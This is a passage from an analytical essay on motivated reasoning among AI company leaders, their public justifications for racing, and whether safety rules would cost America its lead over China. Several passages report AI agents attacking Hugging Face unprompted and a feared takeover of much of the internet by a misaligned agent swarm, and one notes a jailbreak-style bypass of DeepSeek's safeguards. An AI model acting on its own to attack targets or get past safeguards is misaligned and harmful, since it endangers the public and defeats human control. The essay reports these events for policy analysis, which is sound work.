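| Chance that the rival would pause | 10% | 25% | about 4% |
| Chance that the analyst is an expert | 50% | 17% | 64% |

A colleague who started at 50% on the rival would still give the analyst a 50% chance of being an expert, whichever memo arrived. The executive has updated perfectly, but she might look biased to him because she praises the welcome memo and criticizes the unwelcome one. So accepting one memo after a quick read and sending the other back with a page of objections does not, on its own, prove motivated reasoning.

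But if she reached her 90% years ago through a one-sided search, honest reasoning since then will have helped preserve the error. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* describes the same habit among scientists, who accept results that fit their hypothesis and look for flaws in those that don't. According to the article, it is debatable whether this is irrational, but one result is that bad theories last longer than they should.

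The objection weakens some of these experiments much more than others. Edwards and Smith (1996) described it as widely accepted that people scrutinize arguments more closely when the arguments conflict with their prior beliefs. Ditto and Lopez's students presumably believed they were healthy, so they had some reason to doubt a strip of paper that implied otherwise. Prior beliefs can't explain the lawsuit results, though, because nobody had an opinion about the motorcyclist before being randomly assigned a side, and the same goes for the debaters.

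Even in those experiments, desire may not be the cause of the bias. Advocates spend their time thinking up arguments for one side, and those arguments then come to mind more easily when they try to be impartial. Moore and colleagues discuss this explanation, which has more to do with memory and attention. The distinction is important for judging an executive's character, but it matters much less to a legislator deciding how far to rely on the executive's opinion of a bill, since the opinion is slanted either way.

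People's expectations can also create evidence that seems to confirm them. Autor describes an experiment in which Kassin and colleagues had people interrogate suspects, some of whom had carried out a mock theft. Some interrogators had heard that 80% of suspects were guilty, and others that only 20% were. These figures strongly affected whom they believed guilty afterwards. Observers who listened to tapes thought suspects sounded more defensive when the interrogator was more suspicious. Interrogators also reported pressing innocent suspects hardest, perhaps because innocent people kept denying the charge. A developer that expects its rivals to race might similarly treat them in ways that make them look, and become, less cooperative.

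### From the laboratory to a frontier company

The sums in these experiments were tiny, and serious stakes can sometimes make people more careful. Kunda reviews evidence that people who have a reason to be accurate think harder and make fewer errors, provided that they know a better method. But an executive also has more to gain from believing the convenient answer. A chief executive who misjudges the demand for data centres loses money within a few years, whereas wrongly believing that the world is safer with his company in the lead may make him money until it is too late to correct the mistake.

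Expertise gives little protection against self-serving belief in the available studies. *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995) reported that only people assigned to roles in which they had extensive experience were over-optimistic about the likely outcome. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan says that motives can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that expert scientists are sometimes prone to this too. On Kunda's account, the main restraint on wishful belief is the need to justify it, and expertise presumably loosens that restraint by helping people build justifications that a novice could not.

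Experience helps most when it brings quick and clear feedback. Babcock and colleagues doubt that even trial lawyers get enough of it, because a lawyer who keeps losing can blame unfair judges. Leaders of AI companies get far less feedback. The pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, so leaders who believe that a long pause would be disastrous have never had that belief tested.

Public criticism may or may not make a company reason more carefully. In studies that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgments to others reasoned more carefully, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. This suggests that critics have more effect on a company when it is forming its position on a bill than at a hearing months later. Moore and colleagues also point out that when people answer to someone whose preferences they know, their judgments tend to drift towards those preferences.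 Executives answer to investors, who generally want growth, and to employees, many of whom joined because they accepted the company's reasons for existing. They may not feel answerable to a critic whom they expect to disagree with everything they do.

Self-selection is the biggest obstacle to applying these results to people outside the experiments. Lawyers' predictions about their own cases tend to favour their own side, but as Spamann (2024) explains, lawyers partly choose which side to work for, so they may have favoured it before they took the job. Similarly, a researcher who accepts the "better us" argument is more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and one who rejects it may go to a university or a campaign group. If we found that most of Anthropic's staff believe the argument, we would therefore learn little about whether the job had changed anyone's mind.

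An average also can't be used to tell whether a particular person is biased. Stark and Milyavsky gave 468 American law students a simulated injury case, and say theirs was the first study of why some people are more susceptible to these biases than others. The trait they studied was the desire for clear answers over ambiguity. As far as published research shows, nobody has measured that trait, or any similar one, in the people who run frontier developers.

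There seems to be no published experiment on motivated reasoning among the leaders or staff of AI developers. The idealised race experiment, in which players who fell behind took more risks, used volunteers. The other experiments found that having a side, and having to argue for it, tends to move sincere beliefs towards that side, even among professionals and even in private. The direction of that effect carries over to AI developers, but its size doesn't, so an eight-point difference among auditors can't be converted into a probability that a given chief executive is wrong about a given bill.

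Researchers could test directly for self-serving belief by giving staff at several developers the same description of a safety incident and changing only the name of the company responsible. They could do the same with a draft rule, changing only which company it would delay. If staff at every company judged the incident less serious when their own employer was responsible, or the rule worse drafted when it would delay their own employer, the company's name would have caused the difference, because the text would be otherwise identical. Testing new recruits in their first week and again a year later would help separate the effect of the job from their reasons for taking it, though some who changed their minds would have left by then.

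## How company leaders have explained their place at the frontier

Given the mock-lawsuit experiments, a view that someone held before taking a side deserves extra weight, and Altman published his before founding OpenAI. In February 2015, about ten months before the company existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In a second post he asked governments to regulate it, ideally in a way that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", since so much depended on the first such system. Altman was then running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, so he was not disinterested, but he had no AI laboratory to protect. He can't have invented the danger to justify a company he hadn't yet founded. He was already dividing developers into good and bad, though he didn't name the good ones.

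### OpenAI's reasons

When Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, announced OpenAI in December 2015, they wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI would come within reach. When it did, they argued, there should be a leading institution "which can prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". They hoped OpenAI would be that institution because, as a non-profit, it owed investors no return.

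OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and has since raised enormous sums from investors. A non-profit foundation is still part of its structure, but its leaders can no longer argue that the company has no financial stake in the outcome. They still argue that it belongs at the frontier. Motivated reasoning could explain why they kept this conclusion after losing their first premise for it. They may also have had other reasons from the start, so the arguments they gave later need to be examined too.

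In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how things turned out, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. It also promised to stop competing with another careful project, and start helping it, if that project came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This promise follows from the "better us" argument, because anyone who only wants a careful developer in front shouldn't mind which one it is. However, the charter left OpenAI to decide whether a rival was careful enough.

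In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), Altman gave a safety reason for building early. If developers reach powerful AI while chips are scarce, each further improvement has to wait for more chips, which gives society time to adapt. If they reach it later, when there is a large stock of computing power, capabilities could jump suddenly. The argument is reasonable, but it works only while chips stay scarce, and OpenAI has helped to remove that scarcity. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman lists "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" among the things OpenAI does that look weird, and explains that the goal is prosperity for everyone.

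Altman, Brockman and Sutskever returned to the question in May 2023, in the post on governing superintelligence. They expected great benefits from superintelligence and thought stopping its development would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway. They didn't want heavy oversight of ordinary AI, and The Decoder quotes their warning not to "water down the focus" on the most powerful systems by applying similar standards to much weaker ones. But they also suggested that the main developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. When Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits in November 2026, they were returning to an idea they had published three and a half years earlier, so it would be unfair to accuse them of suddenly changing their minds.

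By 2026, Altman's main reason for building AI was to distribute power. He writes in *Our principles* that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or power will be decentralized among people, and that OpenAI wants to get AI to as many people as possible. In June, OpenAI called a future with broadly distributed power "the safer future". On 14 September, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman named two ways AI could go very badly: humans could lose control to it, or power could concentrate in one person or company. The November essay adds that competition helps prevent such a concentration. In a passage that Mint quotes, Altman and Brockman say they want an ecosystem in which "many companies can succeed".

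This argument differs from "better us than them" because it depends on there being several strong developers, not on OpenAI being more careful than the others. There would still be several if OpenAI dropped to third or fourth place. In 2015, when Google had bought DeepMind and had few serious rivals, one more laboratory could make a real difference to the balance of power, but it is harder to say that of any single American company today. The argument therefore can't justify resisting a rule on the ground that it would cost OpenAI its lead. It also conflicts with the race models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which more competitors mean more danger. Altman would have to say how much risk of catastrophe he would accept in exchange for less concentrated power, and he hasn't.

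### Anthropic's reasons

Amodei's worry about AI also predated his company. In 2016, while at Google, he co-wrote a widely read paper on how AI systems could cause accidents. He recalls being haunted then by whether to work in the field at all. He rejected the idea that building AI was like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and decided that how it was built also mattered.

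Dario Amodei explained why he left OpenAI in an early 2025 interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said he and his future co-founders had noticed that models kept getting better as developers added data and computing power. They expected the technology to matter enormously and thought somebody had to build it properly. He said they didn't feel OpenAI's leaders took this seriously, but he wouldn't go into detail. He called the years since then almost a "side-by-side experiment" in two ways of doing things.

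It is a poor experiment because the two companies copy and race each other, so neither shows what would have happened without the other, and because the man reporting the results runs one of them. He does offer some evidence that outsiders can check. Anthropic paid for research on the inner workings of AI models for about four years when it had no commercial value, and published all of it. Anthropic was also the first to adopt a policy that ties stricter safeguards to more capable models, and he says the other companies followed within months. Governments were pressing for such policies at the time, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's example influenced the other companies. If it did, that happened in 2023, when OpenAI had the stronger model, which supports being near the front more than being first.

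Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) argues that the most serious dangers may appear only in models close to human ability, so safety research needs an organization that can train such models and still put safety first. This argument doesn't depend on influencing rivals. Anthropic acknowledged that a safety company at the frontier may speed up the AI progress it worries about. It wrote that it generally didn't publish its work on improving capabilities, because it did not wish to advance the rate of progress.

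This research argument is probably Anthropic's strongest reason for training frontier models, but it gives little support for leading the field. A company four months behind the leader can study nearly all the same problems four months later. Outside researchers can also study the leader's models if the leader gives them access, and embedded evaluators already do this to some extent. A law that delays a careful developer by a few months would hardly affect its research, and might help by giving researchers more time with each model.

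The shortest version of the "better us" argument appears in the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, which sets out how the company wants the model to think and behave. Anthropic calls its strategy "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than "to cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". The argument depends on powerful AI coming regardless, and it assumes that Anthropic is one of the safety-focused developers. In the same document, the company writes that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Anthropic therefore presents its bet as a second-best option, and a company that believes this should want rules that bring the world closer to what a wiser civilization would do.

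In November Amodei denied that "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Besides the effect on recruitment, he hopes that other companies will adopt published safety methods and that detailed analyses of the risks will help the public supervise the industry. None of this requires Anthropic to win. thezvi doubts that the distinction matters much in practice, because a company that races for superintelligence in order to influence others draws them into that race as well as the race to the top. He thinks Anthropic's idea of "the top" is far too low to justify the racing. A reader who rates Anthropic's safety methods more highly could accept his point about racing and still conclude that it is justified.

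Both the 2023 text and the 2026 essay give a condition under which Anthropic would change course. *Core Views* says that if making advanced AI safe is practically impossible, Anthropic's job would be to produce the evidence and sound the alarm. Amodei writes in Part 2 that if the company ever stopped believing that safe AI was possible, "we would stop". Few executives commit themselves this far in public. But neither text names a result that would settle whether safe AI is possible, and the people who would have to recognize such a result have the most to lose from it.

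### Musk, Sutskever, Hassabis and Zuckerberg

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. He had registered xAI in Nevada about two weeks earlier. In April he said on television that he was starting late but wanted to create "a third option" besides Google and OpenAI. He planned an AI that would seek the truth and try to understand the universe, and he thought it would be safer because it would find humans too interesting to destroy. Two years later he told a start-up audience that AI was happening whether or not he took part, and that he would rather take part than watch.

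Signing the letter didn't contradict founding xAI. The letter asked for a common rule, and Musk may have thought that if nobody accepted it, he would do better to join the race. But the pause would also have served his interests, since a halt above the level of GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI without holding back xAI, which had no model. His theory about curiosity is also a weak basis for claiming to be the careful developer, because people dissect many of the things they are curious about.

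Sutskever accepted that superintelligence was coming but rejected the idea that a laboratory has to sell products to stay in front. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to release no product except a safe superintelligence. This would keep its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". He and his co-founders still intended to race, advancing capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had become less sure about going straight to superintelligence without releasing anything, partly because people need to see powerful AI in use before they take it seriously. This brought him closer to what his competitors already did. He may have learned something they already knew, or he may have been influenced by the difficulty of running a laboratory that spends billions without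 customers.

Hassabis has said for years that he would have liked the last steps towards AGI to be a joint scientific effort, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too, and he said he thought so. Of the leaders discussed here, he distinguishes most plainly between slowing alone and slowing together. His answer was easy to give, since nobody expected every country to agree. Still, it commits him to the view that Google DeepMind keeps its present pace because of competition, not because of the value of speed.

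Zuckerberg fears a different "them", a few companies that could come to control AI. In a 2024 essay in favour of open models, he argued that publishing weights would prevent this and make the world safer. In 2025 he contrasted Meta's plan, a personal superintelligence for each user, with the plans of unnamed others who, he said, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally and leave people living on handouts from its output. He conceded that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. In September 2026 he saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown. This fits his earlier argument, because if the main danger is that too few people will control AI, slowing everyone down does nothing to reduce it. His position also suited Meta's interests, since the company was behind its competitors.

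These accounts show how the reasoning leads to more companies. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI, Musk distrusted both OpenAI and Google, and Sutskever distrusted the product race in general. Each new founder assumed that somebody would build the technology, and each made the field more crowded for the next. This could happen even if all of them were sincere. But "others will build it anyway" was truer in 2024 than in 2015 partly because people had acted on that belief.

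### Reasons for resisting a rule

Very little of this is an argument against regulation. When leaders have resisted binding rules, they have mostly given other reasons, which need to be judged separately.

Amodei's main objection has been timing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but didn't know in what form or how to test for it. He thought a law written then would probably miss the worst risks and create pointless work, so Anthropic asked only for transparency. He bases this on the company's experience with its own safety policy. He writes that with a fixed list of requirements, unimportant items are very likely to end up taking 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest dangers aren't on the list. This would be harder to fix in a law, because a legislature can't revise a law as easily as a company can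 revise its own policy.

The 95% is an illustration, not a measurement, but the difficulty is real, and other people who wanted AI regulation recognized it too. However, the reasoning counts only against rigid lists of requirements. A law can also create an agency to update the requirements, as happens with aircraft, and Amodei now recommends that model. Waiting for clear evidence also favours the developers, who keep building while the evidence accumulates and who hold most of it.

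Amodei has also argued from fairness. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to bear significant costs, but that a law imposes costs on people who don't believe in the risk and might be right. He therefore wants stronger rules to wait for "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger". The distinction is principled, but a company that trains a dangerous technology also imposes risk on people who never agreed to it. When Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic, they had only a theory that their presence would lower the total risk. He is asking for stronger evidence to restrict the technology by law than he needed to start building it, which is the kind of difference in standards that Ditto and Lopez found in their students.

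He does not claim in these passages that a law binding all American developers would hand the lead to a less careful one. He argues nearly the reverse in the January essay, where he says that the worst companies can endanger everyone whatever the best ones do, that competition will make it harder for all of them to concentrate on safety, and that "the only solution is legislation". He adds that the least responsible companies are the ones that oppose regulation most strongly. In his published reasoning, he uses the "better us" argument to justify building AI, and cites bad drafting, bad timing and foreign rivals as reasons for caution about rules. The company's record on actual bills would show whether its lobbyists have kept to that division.

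Altman's public position on binding rules has moved further. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that making developers get approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. In August 2026, about a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he said on a podcast that trading liberty for safety had always been "a long-term net loss". News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026) quotes the remark and points out that OpenAI doesn't let outsiders inspect its systems. Altman's claim about history is far too strong, since food inspection and speed limits take away some liberty for safety and few people want to give them up.

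By November Altman was asking for limits on superintelligence. He admitted that this was "not a natural position" for him, adding that he loved technological acceleration but "people more". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks him for voicing this concern when he is in a position to slow AI down. Altman was wary of governments in both statements, even if the second looks like a reversal. In August he was afraid of what governments might do in the name of safety. In November, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes, he and Brockman proposed standards that laboratories would agree among themselves, with no specific role for governments, whereas Amodei wants a law.

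That difference could reflect Altman's principles, but an agreement among companies is also easier for a company to accept. OpenAI doesn't consistently oppose state involvement, either. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards, as Constantin reports, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called that month for closer cooperation between governments and AI companies, according to Outlook Business. In the November essay, Altman and Brockman also promise that OpenAI would sooner give up on superintelligence altogether than let people lose control of what happens to them. That promise would be expensive to keep, but it has the same weakness as Anthropic's promise to stop, because the company will decide when it applies.

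### How Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

Amodei made the clearest change of any leader, in four long essays within a year. The first came out on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings.

| Essay | Amodei's view of slowing down or binding rules | His reasons |
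|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Stopping or substantially slowing AI is "fundamentally untenable"; a slight moderation may be possible | Another company would build it nearly as fast, and authoritarian countries would keep going |
| June 2026 | Time for binding tests, with power to block a release; no call yet for a slower pace | Claude Mythos Preview had proved that the dangers were real |
| September 2026 | "We must slow the pace" of improvement in capabilities | AI had begun to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face |
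| November 2026 | The law should limit the pace; a full stop is still infeasible and undesirable | The same, with more urgency |

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives the fullest explanation. He writes that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Then, in the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He judged that the 2023 calls for a pause "made little sense back then" because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later AI. He thinks that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models,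 and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

This partly fits his earlier writing. In January he had said that much stronger action might eventually be justified, but that it would take more concrete evidence of danger. In September he pointed to such evidence and asked for stronger action. Stating a condition in advance and then acting on it looks more like following evidence than improvising. But the condition was vague, and one of his two reasons was not entirely new. He had already written in January that AI was substantially speeding up Anthropic's own work and might build its successors unaided within one or two years, though by September the process was faster than he had expected.

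His essays explain less well why slowing down became possible. In January he objected that it couldn't work because, even if every company in the democracies slowed down by agreement or by law, the authoritarian countries would simply continue. The two developments that he says convinced him make slowing down more necessary, but not more feasible. His plan partly answers the objection, with embedded evaluators to check that companies keep their promises and export controls to hold back China. But he had already proposed the controls in January, when he said they would allow only a slight slowdown. The difference between his January and September positions may be partly one of emphasis, since the September plan doesn't halt training and he says that progress will still seem fast. The 60-to-90-day wait he has since proposed would have to be applied to four to six new models to add one year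 in total, even if developers made no progress while they waited.

Amodei's verdict on 2023 is the least convincing part, because Anthropic's own history counts against it. *Core Views*, published the same month as the pause letter, said the company did not want to speed up progress, which would not have mattered if extra time were useless. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first Claude for about six months, partly because it wasn't sure the model was safe and partly because it didn't want to "kick off a race". The company was also doing safety research on those early models, including research into their inner workings that he still cites with pride. In July 2023 he warned a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might help far more people carry out biological attacks. An extra year would have helped people prepare for that, regardless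 of how much the models of the time could teach anyone about alignment.

His June essay supports the same conclusion. In it, he complains that government action on AI is at least a year behind the technology. A one-year delay starting in 2023 might have closed that gap.

He could fairly reply that legislators would have wasted the year, since he recalls in the same essay that almost nobody in power took the danger seriously until they could see it. Delaying weak models is also different from delaying strong ones. A pause in 2023 would have made today's models arrive later, but it wouldn't have given researchers longer to work with them. If chip production had continued during the pause, developers could also have made up some of the lost time afterwards. So a slowdown now may well be worth more than the same slowdown then, but that is a much weaker claim than saying the earlier one made little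 sense.

Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint in January on his blog, thezvi. Amodei had said that some of the "least sensible voices" dominated the public debate of 2023 and 2024, demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei was using "doomerism" as a slur to place himself in a reasonable middle. Amodei was right that some campaigners had overstated their case. But by September he wanted a slower pace himself, and he still gave the people who had asked for one in 2023 no credit for being early.

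Anthropic's commercial position had also changed. It was behind OpenAI at the time of the pause letter, but by September 2026 it was one of the leaders and two months from listing its shares. A slowdown that binds every company keeps the leaders ahead, so a cynic can say that Amodei began arguing for one once Anthropic had a position to protect. But a company guided only by its competitive position would have had good reason to support the pause in 2023, since it would have stopped OpenAI at GPT-4 while Anthropic, whose best model was weaker, caught up. Anthropic didn't support it. Perhaps a ceiling at GPT-4 would have scared off the investors it needed for larger models. That would make the cynical account fit both dates, but because the account can explain support and opposition equally well, its fit is weak evidence that it is true.

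Self-interest explains his judgement of the past better than it explains his call to slow down. If a slower pace was already worth having in 2023, Anthropic spent three years helping to drive a race it should have been trying to restrain, and its founders would have to ask whether joining was a mistake. If slowing down only began to make sense in the summer of 2026, they were right to join and right to call for a slowdown later. He may sincerely believe the second account, and the argument about bacteria has some merit. But of all the claims in the September essay, this is the one he had most reason to want to be true and the one his company's earlier statements support least.

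## When a company's lead is equated with a democratic nation's lead

In January 2026, Amodei objected that authoritarian countries would not slow down. In this version of the "better us than them" argument, "them" was chiefly the Chinese government, and "us" was the United States or the democracies together. People can shift from one meaning of "us" to another without noticing. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, senators of both parties said that America had to beat China, and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". His "us" could have meant OpenAI or the country, and a rule can set back one without the other. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes the hearing, argues that fear of falling behind has become a powerful political argument against regulating AI.

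### From one company to the free world

Technology companies were citing the Chinese threat well before ChatGPT. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies like facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which cites the New Yorker.

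Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most forceful case for a national lead in his essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage and wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The "us" in his argument was a nation rather than a company. He accused the AI labs of guarding their secrets badly and expected the government to take over the work, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. He also wanted America to be far enough ahead to use part of its lead for safety. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that, Transformer reports, manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund profits if people follow his advice to build, though he may have just bet on what he already believed.

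In July 2024 Altman argued in the Washington Post that either the United States and its allies or authoritarian states would control the future of AI. He called for better security, many more data centres and power plants, rules on exporting AI technology, and new international institutions. He described a choice between kinds of government, but AI developers would be among the first to benefit from the new data centres and power plants.

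Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that October, proposed that a coalition of democracies scale up AI quickly and restrict its rivals' access to chips. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, he wrote in another essay that AI companies in the democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". By moving from companies to "we", the sentence almost equates commercial success with the survival of democracy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes both essays.

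OpenAI relied on the national argument even more heavily in March 2025, when it submitted its proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in the submission and finds that every proposal invokes it, including the one for looser copyright rules on training data. OpenAI also wanted federal protection from state AI laws. Having to pay for the books it trains on would raise OpenAI's costs immediately, while any effect on the balance of power between democracies and dictatorships would be very indirect.

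Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, has narrower demands. It asks for tighter export controls, action against the copying of American models and support for selling American AI abroad. It does not ask for lighter safety rules. The aim is a 12-to-24-month lead over China by 2028. Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate.

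It also gives evidence that "they" are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. When American government testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This evidence comes from a competitor and a government with its own interest in the contest, but it is more specific than most claims about who is careful.

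### Whose lead a slowdown would reduce

The national lead is the distance between the best American model and the best Chinese one, whichever company makes the American one. Suppose three American companies are nine, eight and six months ahead of China. If only the first stops for three months, its own lead falls to six months, but the national lead only falls from nine months to eight, because the second company now has the best model. If a law stops all three for three months, their order stays the same and the national lead falls to six months.

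So the national argument implies nearly the opposite of the company one. It gives reason to worry about a rule that applies in only one country, but little reason for one company not to slow down alone. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI was a little over six weeks behind Anthropic, by the rough conversion from test scores given earlier. If Anthropic had stopped then, the American lead would have shrunk by only about six weeks, however long the pause lasted, as long as OpenAI kept going.

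A company leader who switches between the two versions of the argument can therefore find a reason to reject any slowdown. The leader can object that OpenAI or Google would pull ahead if the company stopped alone, and that China would pull ahead if a law required the slowdown. Neither reason is dishonest, and both can be partly true. But each has to be weighed against the particular proposal, and a leader who wants to avoid delay has a strong incentive to switch between them.

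The national version of the argument also doesn't depend on one American company being more careful than another. It requires only that some American company lead, so xAI or Meta would satisfy it as well as Anthropic.

An American company's lead is not automatically a lead for democracy. Amadori and colleagues warn that whoever controlled a superintelligent system could escape political checks altogether, even in the country that won the race. Anthropic itself writes that responsibility for the rules and norms of AI should rest with democratically elected governments, which ordinarily exercise that responsibility by passing laws. A company may think a law is foolish, but it can't count the law's defeat as a gain for democracy merely because the company is American.

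Amodei recognized much of this in an interview with ChinaTalk soon after DeepSeek's release. He said Western companies can all be brought under the same law, whereas the United States and China are in "Hobbesian international anarchy", with no authority above them. He agreed with the objection that China would "just jump ahead" if America slowed itself down, calling it "absolutely correct". But he suggested that if export controls put America two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its own AI safe. By that reasoning, the objection is correct only when a rule takes up too much of the lead.

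### What safety rules would cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated what AI safety laws would cost developers. He considered two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and a proposed federal one. They mostly require the biggest developers to be transparent and to test for catastrophic capabilities. He put the yearly budgets of two non-profits that run such tests, METR and Apollo Research, at $5 million and $15 million, and assumed OpenAI would spend $25 million on similar work. Training GPT-6 would probably cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about a thousandth. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staffing and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% in total. He added perhaps another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside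 audits and chips that report their location.

Alexander says America has ten times China's computing power, which he considers worth a lead of one to two years. If training costs 2% more, the largest American model can be about 9.8 times the size of China's largest, instead of ten times. By his figures, that would shorten the lead by three to six days.

He supports the AI safety movement, so he had some reason to want a small number. But even if the rules added 10% to costs, they would take only two to four weeks off the lead. He accepts that ten burdens of that size could decide a close race. Together they would double the cost of training, which by the same conversion would take four to seven months off the lead.

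His method works badly for rules that make developers wait, such as Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, because a company can't make up for the delay by spending more money. The table compares several delays with a lead of four months, roughly the measured lag of the best open-weight models, and with a lead of 18 months, the middle of Anthropic's target range. It assumes that developers make no progress while they wait, which overstates the loss.

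| Measure | Delay | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of an 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules adding 2% to training costs | 3–6 days | 3–5% | About 1% |
| One 60-day wait | 60 days | 49% | 11% |
| One 90-day wait | 90 days | 74% | 16% |
| A six-month halt | 6 months | 150% | 33% |

Competition with China is therefore a serious reason to worry about a long halt, or about repeated waits while the lead is short, but a poor reason to oppose rules about testing and disclosure. A company that cites China equally strongly against both kinds of rule either hasn't compared the delays they would cause or hopes that legislators won't compare them.

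Alexander argues that it is too early to say whether safety rules would slow America down relative to China at all. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. Modest rules now might also prevent a small AI disaster and the much harsher rules that would follow it. These benefits are harder to estimate than the delay from safety rules, but a delay of a few days is so small that the benefits could plausibly outweigh it.

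### A short lead that compounds and can be stolen

The best reply to Alexander is that he assumes too long a lead. America's advantage in computing power should put it one to two years ahead, but Chinese models are much closer than that. Anthropic blames smuggled chips, foreign data centres that Chinese companies can rent, and distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the outputs of another's.

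A short lead may also matter more than it seems to, because AI now helps to build AI. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that in a rapid takeoff a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. Suppose capability doubles every four months and the American lead is four months. The best American model is then twice as capable as the best Chinese one, and a two-month halt in American development would cut that ratio to about 1.4. If a ratio of two would deter an attack and 1.4 would not, the halt would remove the deterrent.

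Companies made this claim about themselves before they made it about countries. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch to investors, which TechCrunch reported in 2023. In it, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". So far the leading American companies have kept overtaking one another. The prediction may still come true, but Anthropic also had an incentive to make it because it was raising money.

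The prospect of a compounding lead creates a difficulty for Anthropic's current position. In May it wrote that America's advantage in chips turns into a durable lead partly because frontier models will help build their successors. In November Amodei proposed a law that would delay using new models for this purpose. The two positions are compatible if export controls lengthen the lead faster than the delays shorten it. If they don't, the law would weaken the process that Anthropic was counting on to keep democracies ahead.

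Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a few months would be decisive. They ask whether a country could dominate the world by being one step ahead, or would need to be far ahead, for example at level 30 when a rival is at level 15. If it would need to be far ahead, a four-month lead would not be decisive, with or without a safety rule. If AI begins to improve itself very quickly, people become more likely to lose control of it, and if they do, no country has the advantage.

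Espionage complicates the argument further. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, the fifth of which would stop a top-priority operation by a powerful state. Amodei told ChinaTalk that keeping models safe from such theft for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible with help from the government and from the models themselves. A thief could use a stolen model while its American owner observed a legal waiting period. But Amodei added that running a stolen model is fairly easy, while using it to develop the next one is much harder.

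The danger of theft is at least as strong an argument against speed as for it. A critique in Lawfare points out that AI knowledge leaks, so racing ahead often speeds up competitors instead of leaving them behind. A developer that races to a more capable model before it can protect it may be building it for its rivals as well.

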